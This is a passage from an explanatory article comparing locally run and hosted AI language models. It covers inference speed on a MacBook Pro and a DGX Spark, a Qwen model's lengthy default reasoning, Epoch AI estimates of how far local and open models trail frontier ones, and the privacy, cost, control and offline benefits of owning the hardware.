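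A Mac's speed depends heavily on which Mac is bought. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran a 17 GB file of the model on a 128 GB MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip and on a DGX Spark. One run produced 3,715 tokens in 137 seconds, or 27 per second. This run was probably on the Mac, because the DGX Spark's bandwidth allows only about 16 tokens per second without speculative decoding. If so, the Mac is more than twice as fast as a GB10 for one user, though still slower than an RTX 3090 should be.

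Speed matters with this model because it reasons at length by default. In Willison's test, it drew a pelican on a bicycle with reasoning turned off. With the default reasoning setting, it wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before a 3,223-token drawing, and the job took 21 minutes. The drawing was much better, but Willison did not think it was worth the wait. At 11 tokens per second, a GB10 would take nearly 39 minutes. The model also produced 160 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. Willison's advice to start with low reasoning effort makes sense for home use.

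### How far do local models trail hosted ones?

Comparing prices is fair only if the models do the job equally well. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), the research organization Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on one RTX 5090 matched the best hosted models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

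The lag depends on the test. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the estimate, it was six or seven months on two academic tests and Artificial Analysis's index, but 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. A 32-billion-parameter model has to be quantized to fit on an RTX 5090, and published scores are usually for the unquantized version.

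Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has no newer estimate for consumer cards, only for open models of any size. It estimates that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average in October 2025 and by four months in May 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If models for a single card still trail the best open models by as much as they did in 2025, they are now roughly 7 to 13 months behind the best hosted models.

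Other comparisons of open models roughly agree. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on December 3 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Tests that developers can't train for tend to show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the gap at 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

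For everyday questions, a model that is a year behind may be good enough. *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (Tunguz, 2026) summarizes a study of more than a million real chat and reasoning queries. In 2025, the best local model matched or beat a leading hosted model on 71.3% of them, up from 23.2% in 2023. Tunguz's headline figure for 2026 is 89%, but that requires another model to pick the most suitable local model for each query, so someone who runs only one model should expect less.

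Even at 89%, about one query in nine gets a worse answer, and those queries are probably harder than average. At these prices, the few minutes it takes to correct a weaker model's mistake can be worth more than a month's savings on tokens. A sensible compromise is to run routine or private work locally and pay for a stronger hosted model for difficult tasks.

### Privacy, control and offline use

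With a local model, prompts and documents never have to leave the building. Knoop and Holtmann point out that sending sensitive data to a hosted model can create problems under laws such as the EU's data protection regulation and HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. A clinic or law firm whose rules forbid sending files to an outside company can't use a hosted model, however cheap, so it has to choose between machines of its own.

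Renting a card offers less privacy than owning one. On a marketplace like Vast.ai, the machine may belong to a stranger who has physical access to it. A dedicated machine from an established cloud company is safer, but the customer still has to trust that company. Owning the hardware doesn't guarantee privacy either, since a badly configured server can expose every conversation to the internet.

One person can keep everything at home fairly cheaply, for about $325 a year (90 cents a day) more than paying per token. A $1,900 computer with a used RTX 3090 costs about $320 a year if it loses half its value in three years, and two hours of generation a day adds $66 a year in electricity. The same work costs about $60 a year at the median hosted price, assuming ten prompt tokens for each answer token.

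Owners also decide when their model changes. A company can withdraw a hosted model or replace it with a version that answers differently, which is a serious problem for a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment or a business that tested its prompts on the old one. Hosts of open models may also run them at a lower precision than the customer expects. A downloaded file does not change, and its owner can choose the quantization, add adapters and inspect the model's internal calculations.

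A local model also keeps working without an internet connection, which is useful on a ship or at a remote field station. Willison, for example, had Qwen3.8-27B build a small web tool offline on a laptop. Running a model locally also protects the owner from a host's outages, usage limits and price increases, but the owner has to repair or replace the hardware when it fails.
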